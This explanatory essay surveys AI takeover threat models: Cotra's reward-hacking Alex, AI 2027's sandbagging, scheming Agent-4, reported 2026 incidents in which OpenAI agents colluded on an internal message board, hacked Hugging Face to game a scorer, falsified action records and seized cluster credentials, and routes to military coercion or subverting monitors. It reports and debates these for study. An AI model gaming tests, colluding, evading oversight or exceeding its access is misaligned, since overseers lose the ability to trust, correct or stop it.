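Martin argues that alignment problems people can patch for a while may be more dangerous than problems they cannot patch at all. Patches that always work would prevent a catastrophe, and if patches never work, a run of obvious failures may persuade people to stop building such systems. The worst case is that patches work on weaker systems and fail on stronger ones, because each success encourages people to hand more over to AI. This argument depends on people learning from the obvious failures, but an AI adviser that misled a government, or a weapon that attacked the wrong city,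 might instead damage the institutions that would have to respond.

### Could one system still pull ahead?

Slow progress could still end with a single winner rather than many systems in control. The idea that a decisive strategic advantage does not require a fast takeoff goes back at least to *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016). The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo developed a version of it in 2019, in reply to people who thought Christiano's picture ruled out a single winner.

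Kokotajlo supposed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world in technology could probably have conquered it during or after the Industrial Revolution. At the faster pace, a lead of four months to three years should be enough, and such leads are fairly common in the technology industry. A company that kept its discoveries secret could use both its own ideas and everyone else's published ones, so its lead should grow. In the resulting takeover story, many AI systems work across the economy until one of them gets more computing power, puts more effort into improving itself and becomes far more capable than the others. This resembles Bostrom's story, but takes place in a world that AI has already transformed.

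Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 30 secret ideas and its nearest rival finds 10 a year, which puts the company three years ahead. If general progress makes the rival ten times faster, the same 30 ideas give the company a lead of less than four months, and it would need 300 to stay three years ahead. It could have that many only if it were responsible for a large part of the world's progress. Faster progress therefore shortens leads as well as making a short lead valuable.

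This makes a single winner less likely but still possible. Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He imagines AI systems taking over the company, and the company then taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks rather than by fighting it. But by 2021 he found a version of Christiano's second story most plausible, in which powerful AI systems join together to replace the existing order.

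### Would companies carry on after a warning?

In a story about sudden superintelligence, people have no time to react. A story that lasts for years has to explain why people keep deploying AI after it starts to cause accidents, and the usual explanation is competition. Martin compares two precedents. After 1945, governments with nuclear weapons did not use them even in wars where they might have helped. But countries kept burning fossil fuels long after the first good evidence of climate change. Restraint is easier when the damage is quick and certain and falls on whoever causes it. AI that raises profits this year and weakens human control over the next ten is more like fossil fuels than nuclear weapons.

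Before the incidents of 2026, the leading companies mostly behaved as this explanation predicts. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic withdrew an earlier promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes a June statement in which Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company that reasons this way may want everyone to slow down but still refuse to slow down first.

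OpenAI did slow down first. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems and an unreleased model called Astra had shown signs of dangerous hacking ability, it paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to research, and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the company had never paused any development over safety before, and that its own policy required a pause once a model reached a "critical" level of risk. This counts against the strongest version of the assumption, that no company in a race will slow down alone.

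It counts much less against a weaker version, in which companies stop briefly, make repairs and continue. Anthropic said that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither is stopping". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that by 1 September the company had confirmed that Astra was at the critical level, and that it was preparing stronger safeguards for the model's release. OpenAI has since released Astra.

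Despite the repairs, on 20 September an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company's safety case had assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In November it brought in assessors from four outside organisations to examine its models' alignment and its monitoring (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

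The sequence resembles the early part of Christiano's later story, where each failure leads people to add more sensors. In this case, though, engineers could still understand both the fault and the repair, and the September incident did less harm than the one before it. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety organisation Fathom told Axios that the length of such pauses will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment. A company that cannot verify alignment directly will have to restart when its measurements look good, and the systems in Christiano's story learn to make such measurements look good.

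Governments could change the incentives for every company at once. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of several American state laws on AI said in September that the incidents "should serve as a warning shot to us all". That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and other developers supported him. But White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found that policymakers around the world could not agree on a response. Amodei asked Congress for regulation again in November, and Terry reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

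Some of the resistance comes from people who take the danger of competition seriously. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial "race to the bottom" makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for outside pressure, through government measures that "shift incentives", which suggests the company does not expect voluntary restraint to be enough.

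All of this was also an easier test than the one in Christiano's stories. OpenAI could halt a training run at its own expense while its customers kept using existing models. In the stories, the systems people distrust already run the factories, the police and the army, so switching them off would mean doing without those services until somebody found a replacement.

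## How could AI systems take over from inside the company that builds them?

A company would find it much harder to halt its AI systems if they were also doing its research. In the takeover story that writers have told most often since 2025, people first come to depend on AI inside an AI company, well before AI runs the world's factories and armies. The company uses its AI systems to build better ones. The systems' goals are subtly wrong, but nobody can prove this in time, and the systems pass those goals on to the ones they design. The story keeps Good's idea of machines that improve machines, but people hand over the work because the results are good, as they do in Christiano's stories.

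### How ordinary training could produce the wrong goals

Ajeya Cotra, who now studies loss of control at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out the reasoning in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). She imagines a company that trains one large model, Alex, on many hard tasks at once, such as writing software and forecasting, and rewards it for whatever human evaluators and other measures score highly. She assumes that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that they rely on simple safety methods that judge a model by its behaviour, and that this kind of training is enough to produce AI that can transform science.

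The problem starts when evaluators reward dishonest work by mistake. Suppose one of Alex's experiments fails. An honest report earns 5 points out of 10, while a report that makes the failure look like a discovery earns 9 if the evaluators don't notice. Over thousands of tasks, training favours a model that does whatever scores best over one that is always honest. If evaluators mark down the tricks they catch, Alex may learn which ones they miss. Alex would need to understand its evaluators and its own training to do this, but a model capable of original research probably would understand both.

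Nick Bostrom uses "treacherous turn" for the point at which an AI that cooperated while it was weak turns against its developers. Alex, the hypothetical AI in Ajeya Cotra's takeover scenario, could reach that point once many copies of it are doing research faster than the staff can follow. If Alex cares about its score, it could then take control of the computers that record that score. If it cares about something else that training happened to produce, it has a reason to stop people from retraining it.

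Cotra concludes that takeover is the likely default under her three assumptions. AI companies have since adopted safety methods beyond those in her second assumption, such as monitoring what models write while they reason, so her conclusion doesn't directly apply to them. The risk of takeover now depends largely on whether these added methods work on a model that understands them.

### *AI 2027*, as far as the vote

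The best-known version of the story is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which trains its models to be especially good at AI research because faster research should keep it ahead of its rivals. The first agents are clumsy, but they become useful programmers during 2026.

In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a model by early 2027, Agent-2, that never stops training. The safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably survive and copy itself if it escaped, though they don't know whether it would try. Chinese spies steal the model's weights, which leaves OpenBrain with a competitor close behind and less reason to be patient.

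In March, Agent-2's research helps produce Agent-3, which writes software better than any person. Agent-3 does much of its thinking in strings of numbers instead of words, so the staff can no longer read its reasoning directly. It sometimes flatters people, hides its failures and uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting. The staff catch fewer lies after more training, but they can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying, the same ambiguity as in Cotra's account.

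By the middle of the year, OpenBrain has automated most of its research and is making progress ten times as fast as it would without AI. Few of its human researchers can still contribute much. In September the company has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 wants to succeed at its tasks and push AI forward, and it treats its other instructions much as a ruthless business treats regulations. Agent-3 monitors Agent-4 but can't keep up. OpenBrain then asks Agent-4 to design Agent-5 and make sure it is safe. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself.

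When the researchers add random noise to Agent-4's workings, its safety research improves, as if it had been deliberately doing that work badly. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception, but none of this is proof. Somebody leaks the findings to the press, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide what to do, with the Chinese project only months behind.

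The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some superficial repairs, and Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that suits its own goals. People come to trust Agent-5, which later cooperates with its Chinese counterpart, and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from communicating freely, catches them lying and shuts them down. It goes back to models that reason in readable language and builds a superintelligence that obeys, which leaves the committee with enormous power. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the sequel, describe the two outcomes as human extinction and "an irreversible concentration of power".

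Yudkowsky and Soares offered Sable as an illustration, but the foreword to *AI 2027* sets a harder goal, "predictive accuracy", while acknowledging that the scenario is one of many possible futures. A reader can ask whether an AI company would really let a system it suspects design a new model, and whether Agent-4 could control its successor's goals when people had failed to control Agent-4's. Sable postponed improving itself because it lacked that kind of control. If Agent-4 lacked it too, it would have less to gain from building Agent-5, and the story would slow down at its most important step.

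### A faster version and a slower one

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, tells a similar story with only one ending. A company called OpenEye trains a model, U3, that soon does most of its research and hides its goals. U3 gets copies of itself running without supervision, first on the company's own computers and then elsewhere. It then provokes a war between the United States and China and releases engineered diseases, and a small number of people survive under its care. In both stories, the company matters because it has the computers, the weights and the means of training the next model. OpenBrain's staff find evidence in time to make a choice, which is a clearer opportunity than OpenEye's staff ever get.

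Two years before *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, with help from Kokotajlo, described a slower kind of takeover in *Tales of Takeover in CCF-World*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The post starts from a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI improves quickly but without a sudden leap. Millions of AI assistants of roughly human ability take over most of the economy within a few years, and no single model gets far ahead. Alexander points out that there need not be a moment when they "go rogue".

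Alexander imagines three to ten companies whose models form rival factions, rather than one AI capturing one company. If a model's deepest values come from its main training, all its copies will share them, whatever jobs they do. The factions might then make deals with one another as countries do, with humans as a weak party. Alexander compares this to Native Americans caught between European powers. Native groups often invited one of those powers to help them against a neighbour. Similarly, the US and China might each hand more over to AI to keep up with the other.

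People have more chances to recover in this version. For instance, a company or government could offer an amnesty that gives a misaligned AI some of what it wants if it confesses. An AI that could take everything would have no reason to accept, but the offer would appeal to one that expected to be only a junior member of a faction. Kokotajlo's main worry was whether people would keep the bargain. He was pessimistic about coexistence in general and gave only about a 5 per cent chance that misaligned AIs would run the economy but obey human laws and leave people some rights.

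### How the dates have moved

The title of *AI 2027* suggests a firmer prediction than its writers made. Lifland and the other contributors note in *AI 2027* that their median dates at publication, the dates by which they thought the chances were even, ranged from 2028 to 2035. They have since published regular revisions through their organisation, the AI Futures Project, using two milestones. An "automated coder" exists when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when the company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI.

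| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 (all the forecasters) |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the first of these changes. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The November change was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and called for a pause or substantial slowdown. Their dates assume that neither happens.

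The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of this speedup by November. Most of the several ways they tried of extending the new trend put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their main model, adjusted to match METR's figure, gave February 2027.

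This relies heavily on one estimate about one company. METR would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and at the bottom of that range AI would have had only a modest effect. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. The extrapolations also share much of their recent evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent measurements would be.

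### How much AI research do AI systems do?

Anthropic has published a graph of how the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation has changed over time. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if that trend continues, a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in late 2027. When they instead extend people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, they get mid-2028. They acknowledge that these estimates may be too high, but neither calculation accounts for AI speeding up its own development.

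A count of automated tasks doesn't measure how much research as a whole has sped up. For progress to be 1.7 times as fast, AI would have to do about 41 per cent of the work instantly while the rest took as long as before. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up progress by that much is a far bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Faster employees would still have to wait for experiments to run.

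AI can speed up a laboratory considerably without being able to replace its best researchers. Much of the work is writing software, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and a company gains from automating these tasks even if people still supply most of the good ideas.

The adjusted model that gave February 2027 is consistent with this. In its median case, AI's "research taste", meaning its skill at choosing which experiments to run, matched that of a median researcher in September 2026, well short of the best researchers. But the forecasters inferred this from METR's estimate of the speed-up, not from a test of what AI systems can invent.

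Interfering with a successor may take less ability than AI research does, because a system that already writes the training code or the monitoring software doesn't need good research ideas to interfere. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gets the opportunity when OpenBrain asks it to design Agent-5, but a weaker system could get one much earlier.

### What OpenAI's agents did

The best evidence about how such systems behave inside a company comes from the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the incident began on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking others for a missing file. Agents that were supposed to work separately began to use the store as a message board. One of OpenAI's teams saw some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a resulting breakdown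 in July didn't understand its significance. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, but after they restarted the tests, agents created another one by 8 July.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which they had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. Some were impossible because of errors in the test. But the agents rarely gave up, and those that put in the most reasoning effort were the main cause of the attack.

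OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents had worked out how to produce any answer within hours. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got the answer, so most of them attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not make this check, and the attack gained them nothing. Early press accounts wrongly said that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

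The agents were fairly well organised. One passed its research to a new agent with the same task, and that new agent became the main coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had done work traceable to the coordinator. Some agents took part in experiments that might ruin their own scores but would produce information for the others. Many looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues found commands that differed from the ones the agent appeared to run. These were all on a small scale.

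Some agents left the board after deciding that the hacking was unethical, and one vetoed a plan to email a real person. But OpenAI describes another agent that stopped because it had no permission to attack an outside company, then continued when a different agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A handful of agents briefly considered telling a human, but none did.

OpenAI's explanation partly supports Cotra's 2022 account. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had then reinforced it. The agents also reasoned at length about how the scorer worked, much as Alex does. But they misjudged the scorer and made little effort to hide from people.

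The outside investigation had limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove confidential material from their report. They had to use AI to read most of the transcripts, and they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did some of that analysis, had misled them about the other agents. They also covered events only up to 13 July. During the following week, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, agents that had taken no part in the attack found keys the others had left behind and used them to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. OpenAI's alarm finally went off on 19 July.

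In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, along with a new process for staff to report problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months later (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). The October disclosure brought OpenAI's published total to 19 cases, most of them from May or June. That total depends on what OpenAI looked for and chose to publish, so it can't show how often agents misbehave or how OpenAI compares with companies that disclose less.

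### From a message board to control of a company

Cotra thinks the Hugging Face attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", in an argument that Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes at length. The figure is her judgement of how far the agents' behaviour has come, not a probability. Many more agents cooperated than in the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, and they took on more ambitious projects and used more deception.

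Another jump of that size, she argues, could lead agents to set up a "rogue deployment", copies of an AI running on the company's computers without the company's knowledge or control. She expects leading agents to be capable of this within about six months of her August post. They could then bring in newer, more capable models, try to give them the group's goals, and weaken the security systems meant to detect the group. The newer models would be better at hiding and expanding the operation. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to the same systems, until they controlled its operations and the development of future AI. In her account, governments and armed forces may by then depend on AI from such companies. The former military pilots, officials and analysts who study that last step may see it very differently. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*,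 doubts that these incidents are a first step towards military power.

 That is one writer's objection, and it doesn't show what military specialists in general believe.

The first step has the most evidence behind it. Agents did gain administrator access to an OpenAI cluster, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that public evidence doesn't rule out a lasting rogue deployment after 12 July. He doubts that there was one, because he thinks the effects would be obvious by now. Sourbut (2026) similarly writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents have broken out of restricted environments and into other people's systems, but that a full escape and the infiltration of an AI company are still hypothetical.

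The later steps have much less support. Nothing published about the incident shows agents trying to change the goals of a future model, which is what Agent-4 does and what Cotra's argument depends on most. A rogue deployment would also have to keep running after the run it started in had ended, but these agents depended on computers that OpenAI was running for its tests, and most of the agents stopped at once when their runs ended on 12 July.

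OpenAI's checks are partly reassuring. The company found that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT also made its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. But OpenAI ran these checks afterwards, knowing what to look for, and the agents had been trying to fool a scorer, not the staff. Monitoring might do worse against agents that were hiding from people.

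### An early stage, or too much persistence?

Some people think talk of takeover misreads what happened. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but still takes the incidents seriously. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this reading, OpenAI gave very persistent systems impossible tasks and weak safeguards, and the systems kept looking for a way to finish.

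This explanation fits most of what investigators know about the agents' motives. The activity centred on tasks that no model had solved, and even the most elaborate projects were attempts to pass a test. The explanation also suggests practical remedies, such as rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which OpenAI says it now does.

In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Olle Häggström discusses an expert's remark that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". He agrees that they did not replace their objective with a new one, but finds it "deeply misleading" to say that they didn't go rogue. The argument from instrumental convergence never required a new agenda, and these agents acquired credentials, computers and allies to pass an exam.

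The two readings therefore conflict less than they seem to, since they differ mainly on whether the danger ends with the task. If it does, better tests and a safe way for agents to give up should remove most of it. If agents carry goals from one run to the next, or adopt them from one another, those fixes won't be enough. There is some evidence for this second possibility, as OpenAI found agents that had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering access and information for the "swarm". But the swarm was still mainly trying to cheat on the test, and it is hard to tell lasting loyalty from a habit of cooperating learned through training on teamwork.

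## How could software defeat armies and governments?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face acquired credentials and computers, but nothing that could stop a person from switching the agents off. To take over, AI systems would need power in the physical world, because a government that has lost control of a data centre can still cut off its electricity or bomb it. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could win a literal war against all of humanity, and that systems of roughly human ability could do it if there were enough of them. Many newcomers, and some soldiers, find this the hardest part of the argument to believe.

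According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. Even that might not be enough to defeat an army. Steckler once commanded a US Army company with about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that a swarm of agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled almost none of that equipment.

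Steckler thinks AI would have to do at least one of three things: take over weapons that armed forces already have, build its own, or get armed forces not to fight back. It would also have to want power, and people would have to be careless enough to let it succeed.

### Taking over existing weapons

In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra argues that armies will give AI control of their weapons because people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. AI already finds flaws in important software so quickly that developers need AI to repair them in time. Cotra expects every country's military to eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against everyone else's AI-run forces. Developers will probably have trained all these systems in similar ways, so rival countries' systems could have the same faults.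 Misaligned American and Chinese systems might then cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed.

Carl Shulman described one way AI could defeat armies and governments in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In his account, AI systems first subvert the computers on which people train and monitor them. After that, the safety reports are always good. Rival powers build robot armies because neither dares to be without one, and the AI systems that write the robots' software leave weaknesses they can use later. Eventually a government gives its largely automated military an order, and the military doesn't obey. Shulman says people lost much earlier, when they lost control of the software that was supposed to restrain the AI.

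Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told 80,000 Hours a similar story in 2025 and called it a "sudden robot coup". He also explained why an off switch might not prevent it. People would need to trigger the switch remotely, so the robots would have to accept an outside signal, but the AI must not be able to tamper with the switch or block the signal. Meeting both conditions is hard against a clever opponent. Steckler cites a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary of such accounts.

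His main objection is that the robot armies do not exist. The US military has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of combat aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms. People operate and guard most of this equipment, which is not connected to the internet. Even the drones the military calls "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots and use narrow software rather than general-purpose models. Somebody has to switch on the small ones by hand, and crews launch many of the larger ones from catapults.

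The military would have to replace much of an arsenal like this before AI could take it over, and Steckler argues that the military replaces equipment very slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command systems until 2019.

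These examples are good evidence of how the military behaves when delay does it little harm, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a rival's robots were winning battles. The US Army did give up its horse cavalry during the Second World War, once it was fighting enemies with tanks.

Some people with military experience expect competition to push humans out of military decisions. Hill and Gerras (2024) argue in *Beyond Belief*, an article for the US Army War College, that moral objections should not limit the development of AI that makes lethal decisions by itself. They say such objections have a "dismal record" of preventing terrible weapons. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, also thinks the speed of war will eventually push humans out of decisions. But he expects the shift to take decades, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of an interview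 with him in October 2025. He agrees with Shulman that the shift will happen, but his timeline is closer to Steckler's.

The change has begun with decisions rather than machinery. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, describes AI that increasingly directs weapons with minimal human oversight. This is consistent with Steckler's description of the hardware, since a crew can launch a drone by hand at a target that software chose.

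In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine how humans might lose their remaining control of military drones. At first, operators command the drones remotely. As the fleets grow to tens of millions, only AI can coordinate them, so governments hand over almost all control. Leaders who want to look tough then program the drones to attack automatically if a rival crosses certain lines. One automatic counterattack sets off another, and no leader wants to appear weak by calling a halt. The war kills almost everyone, although no AI tried to seize power. If governments would accept that much automation for their own reasons, a misaligned system would not have to persuade them to accept it.

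### Building new weapons

An AI that could not capture an arsenal might manufacture its own weapons. Steckler writes that it could build automated factories, take over existing ones, or persuade enough people to make the weapons for it.

Cotra thinks a single AI company could come to threaten the US military. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could become decisive, and the leading company might keep its best systems to itself. With a vast superintelligent workforce that nobody else had, it could plausibly develop advanced weapons quickly. Cotra says this depends on how fast takeoff is. If the company's executives stayed in charge, this would be misuse rather than an AI takeover, but a misaligned system that controlled the company would have the same means.

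Critch and Tsimerman describe a version in which private companies' robots mine materials and build more robots without needing outside suppliers. Legislators see the danger but split along party lines over what to do, and the companies grow strong enough to fight their own governments. The companies' strength comes from ordinary commercial growth, which people can see and many welcome.

Much of the dispute is about whether industry could grow that fast. In Rodriguez's summary of another interview, Kokotajlo agrees that once AI matches people at most thinking tasks, the main limit on its influence will be physical infrastructure. He expects a rapid transformation of the economy to remove that limit, with competition between the United States and China overriding the usual safety concerns. Steckler expects the same physical limits to cause long delays.

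Stealing money would not get an AI past these limits. Shulman says nobody could build "a nation-scale military" with tens of billions of stolen dollars. The money would be more useful for hiring people, some of them criminals, who did not know whom they were working for. They could do physical work for the AI in many places before it had any robots, though any of them might become suspicious and talk.

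An AI would need far more to do without people. Greenblatt thinks it is technically feasible for an AI to kill most people and then rely on its own industrial base, but he is unsure whether there would be enough robots, how many would survive the conflict, and whether the AI's equipment would "decay into ruin" without human maintenance. The fictional AI Sable keeps people alive to run the power stations because it faces the same problem.

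An AI would be in danger while it built its robots. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, suggests that an AI might secretly rule a country through human puppets during this period. The essay points out that the country would be most vulnerable to foreign attack then, and that other AIs could use the delay to capture other countries. Factories, mines and power lines are hard to hide from satellites, so an AI would probably have to disguise them as ordinary economic growth. That would be easy only if many countries were already building robots on a huge scale.

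Greenblatt says the value of intelligence in a takeover is "a big source of disagreement". Most of Steckler's figures would stop mattering if a very capable AI could invent weapons far beyond present ones and make them with little equipment, but greater intelligence would help much less if new weapons still needed years of testing and large supply chains. No experiment so far can settle this, because AI systems that capable do not exist.

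### Making armed forces stand down

An AI might defeat an army without destroying it. Steckler suggests that it might threaten, extort or cajole political and military leaders into ordering their forces to stand down. Or it might control something so dangerous, such as the American nuclear arsenal, that resistance seemed too risky.

Shulman gives the fullest argument for this route. He says an AI that could credibly threaten to cause a pandemic that killed most people would have the bargaining power of a nuclear superpower. A government that discovered the threat and considered bombing the data centres would have to choose between probable mass death now and an offer of good treatment that might not be honest. Shulman thinks many governments would hesitate, and the AI could use the time to build infrastructure that did not depend on people.

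An AI could also offer rewards. Countries that had fallen behind in AI might accept help with technology in return for land, workers and electricity. Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Shulman, doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that each government would worry about another one accepting the offer first. He compared this to the strategy of the Spanish conquistadors, who relied on local allies. He assumes the AI would negotiate at least as well as the most successful human politicians and have much better information about the people it was dealing with.

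Even people who worry about takeover are unsure how much persuasion could achieve. Shulman says propaganda is not a "magic weapon", because people resist it, and he treats it as one tool among several. Greenblatt is not sure that AI could ever quickly get people to act wildly against their own interests. Steckler's version also requires subordinates to obey the order to stand down. A president who surrendered to a machine would be asking thousands of commanders to do the same, and many of them would have working weapons and good reason to think the president had been deceived or coerced.

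Patel also objected that the Viet Cong and the Taliban outlasted the United States with much older weapons. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars, but could not suppress an insurgency within the legal and moral limits they accepted. An AI need not accept those limits, and it could watch individuals through billions of phones and cameras. This is a reasonable answer about holding territory, but it assumes that the AI has already won military control and that the phones and networks still work.

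More recent evidence suggests that better technology does not guarantee victory. Arquilla (2026) writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed again in the war on Iran, even with the help of AI. But the people directing that campaign had political aims and constraints, so it is better evidence about AI as a tool for today's armed forces than about an AI fighting for itself.

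### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all initially sceptical. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They did not consider whether AI would try to kill everyone, and they counted nothing short of complete extinction.

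They examined three dangers that people already regard as existential risks.

| Danger | What the RAND team concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not an extinction threat. Even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive. |
| Pandemics | A plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but AI might combine several diseases. It would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. |
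| Climate change | Not an extinction threat if it came from carbon dioxide. Much stronger industrial gases could make the planet uninhabitable, if AI could have them produced in huge quantities without anyone stopping it. |

The team concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt that as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer calls the task "immensely challenging", but thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He supports safety research but opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits.

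The study is useful evidence against the idea that a clever machine could kill everyone as soon as it wanted to, but it has much less bearing on takeover. A nuclear war that left a few hundred million survivors would not count as extinction, but it could easily destroy every government able to resist. An AI that wanted obedience might only have to threaten such a war. The study also covers only known dangers, so its results do not apply to the new technologies Greenblatt has in mind.

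### Do the obstacles add up?

Steckler accepts that any single obstacle could be overcome. But he argues that so many improbable things would have to happen that the whole sequence is very improbable, which he calls "compounding unlikelihood." The same reasoning could also apply to RAND's four requirements.

The reasoning is sound if the obstacles are independent, but many of them share causes. A government frightened of a rival might weaken three safeguards at once by buying robots in a hurry, giving them more freedom to fire and spending less time testing their off switches. An AI able to deceive the company that built it would probably also be better at deceiving an army. Once the earlier steps have happened, the later ones could be much more likely than they look from the present.

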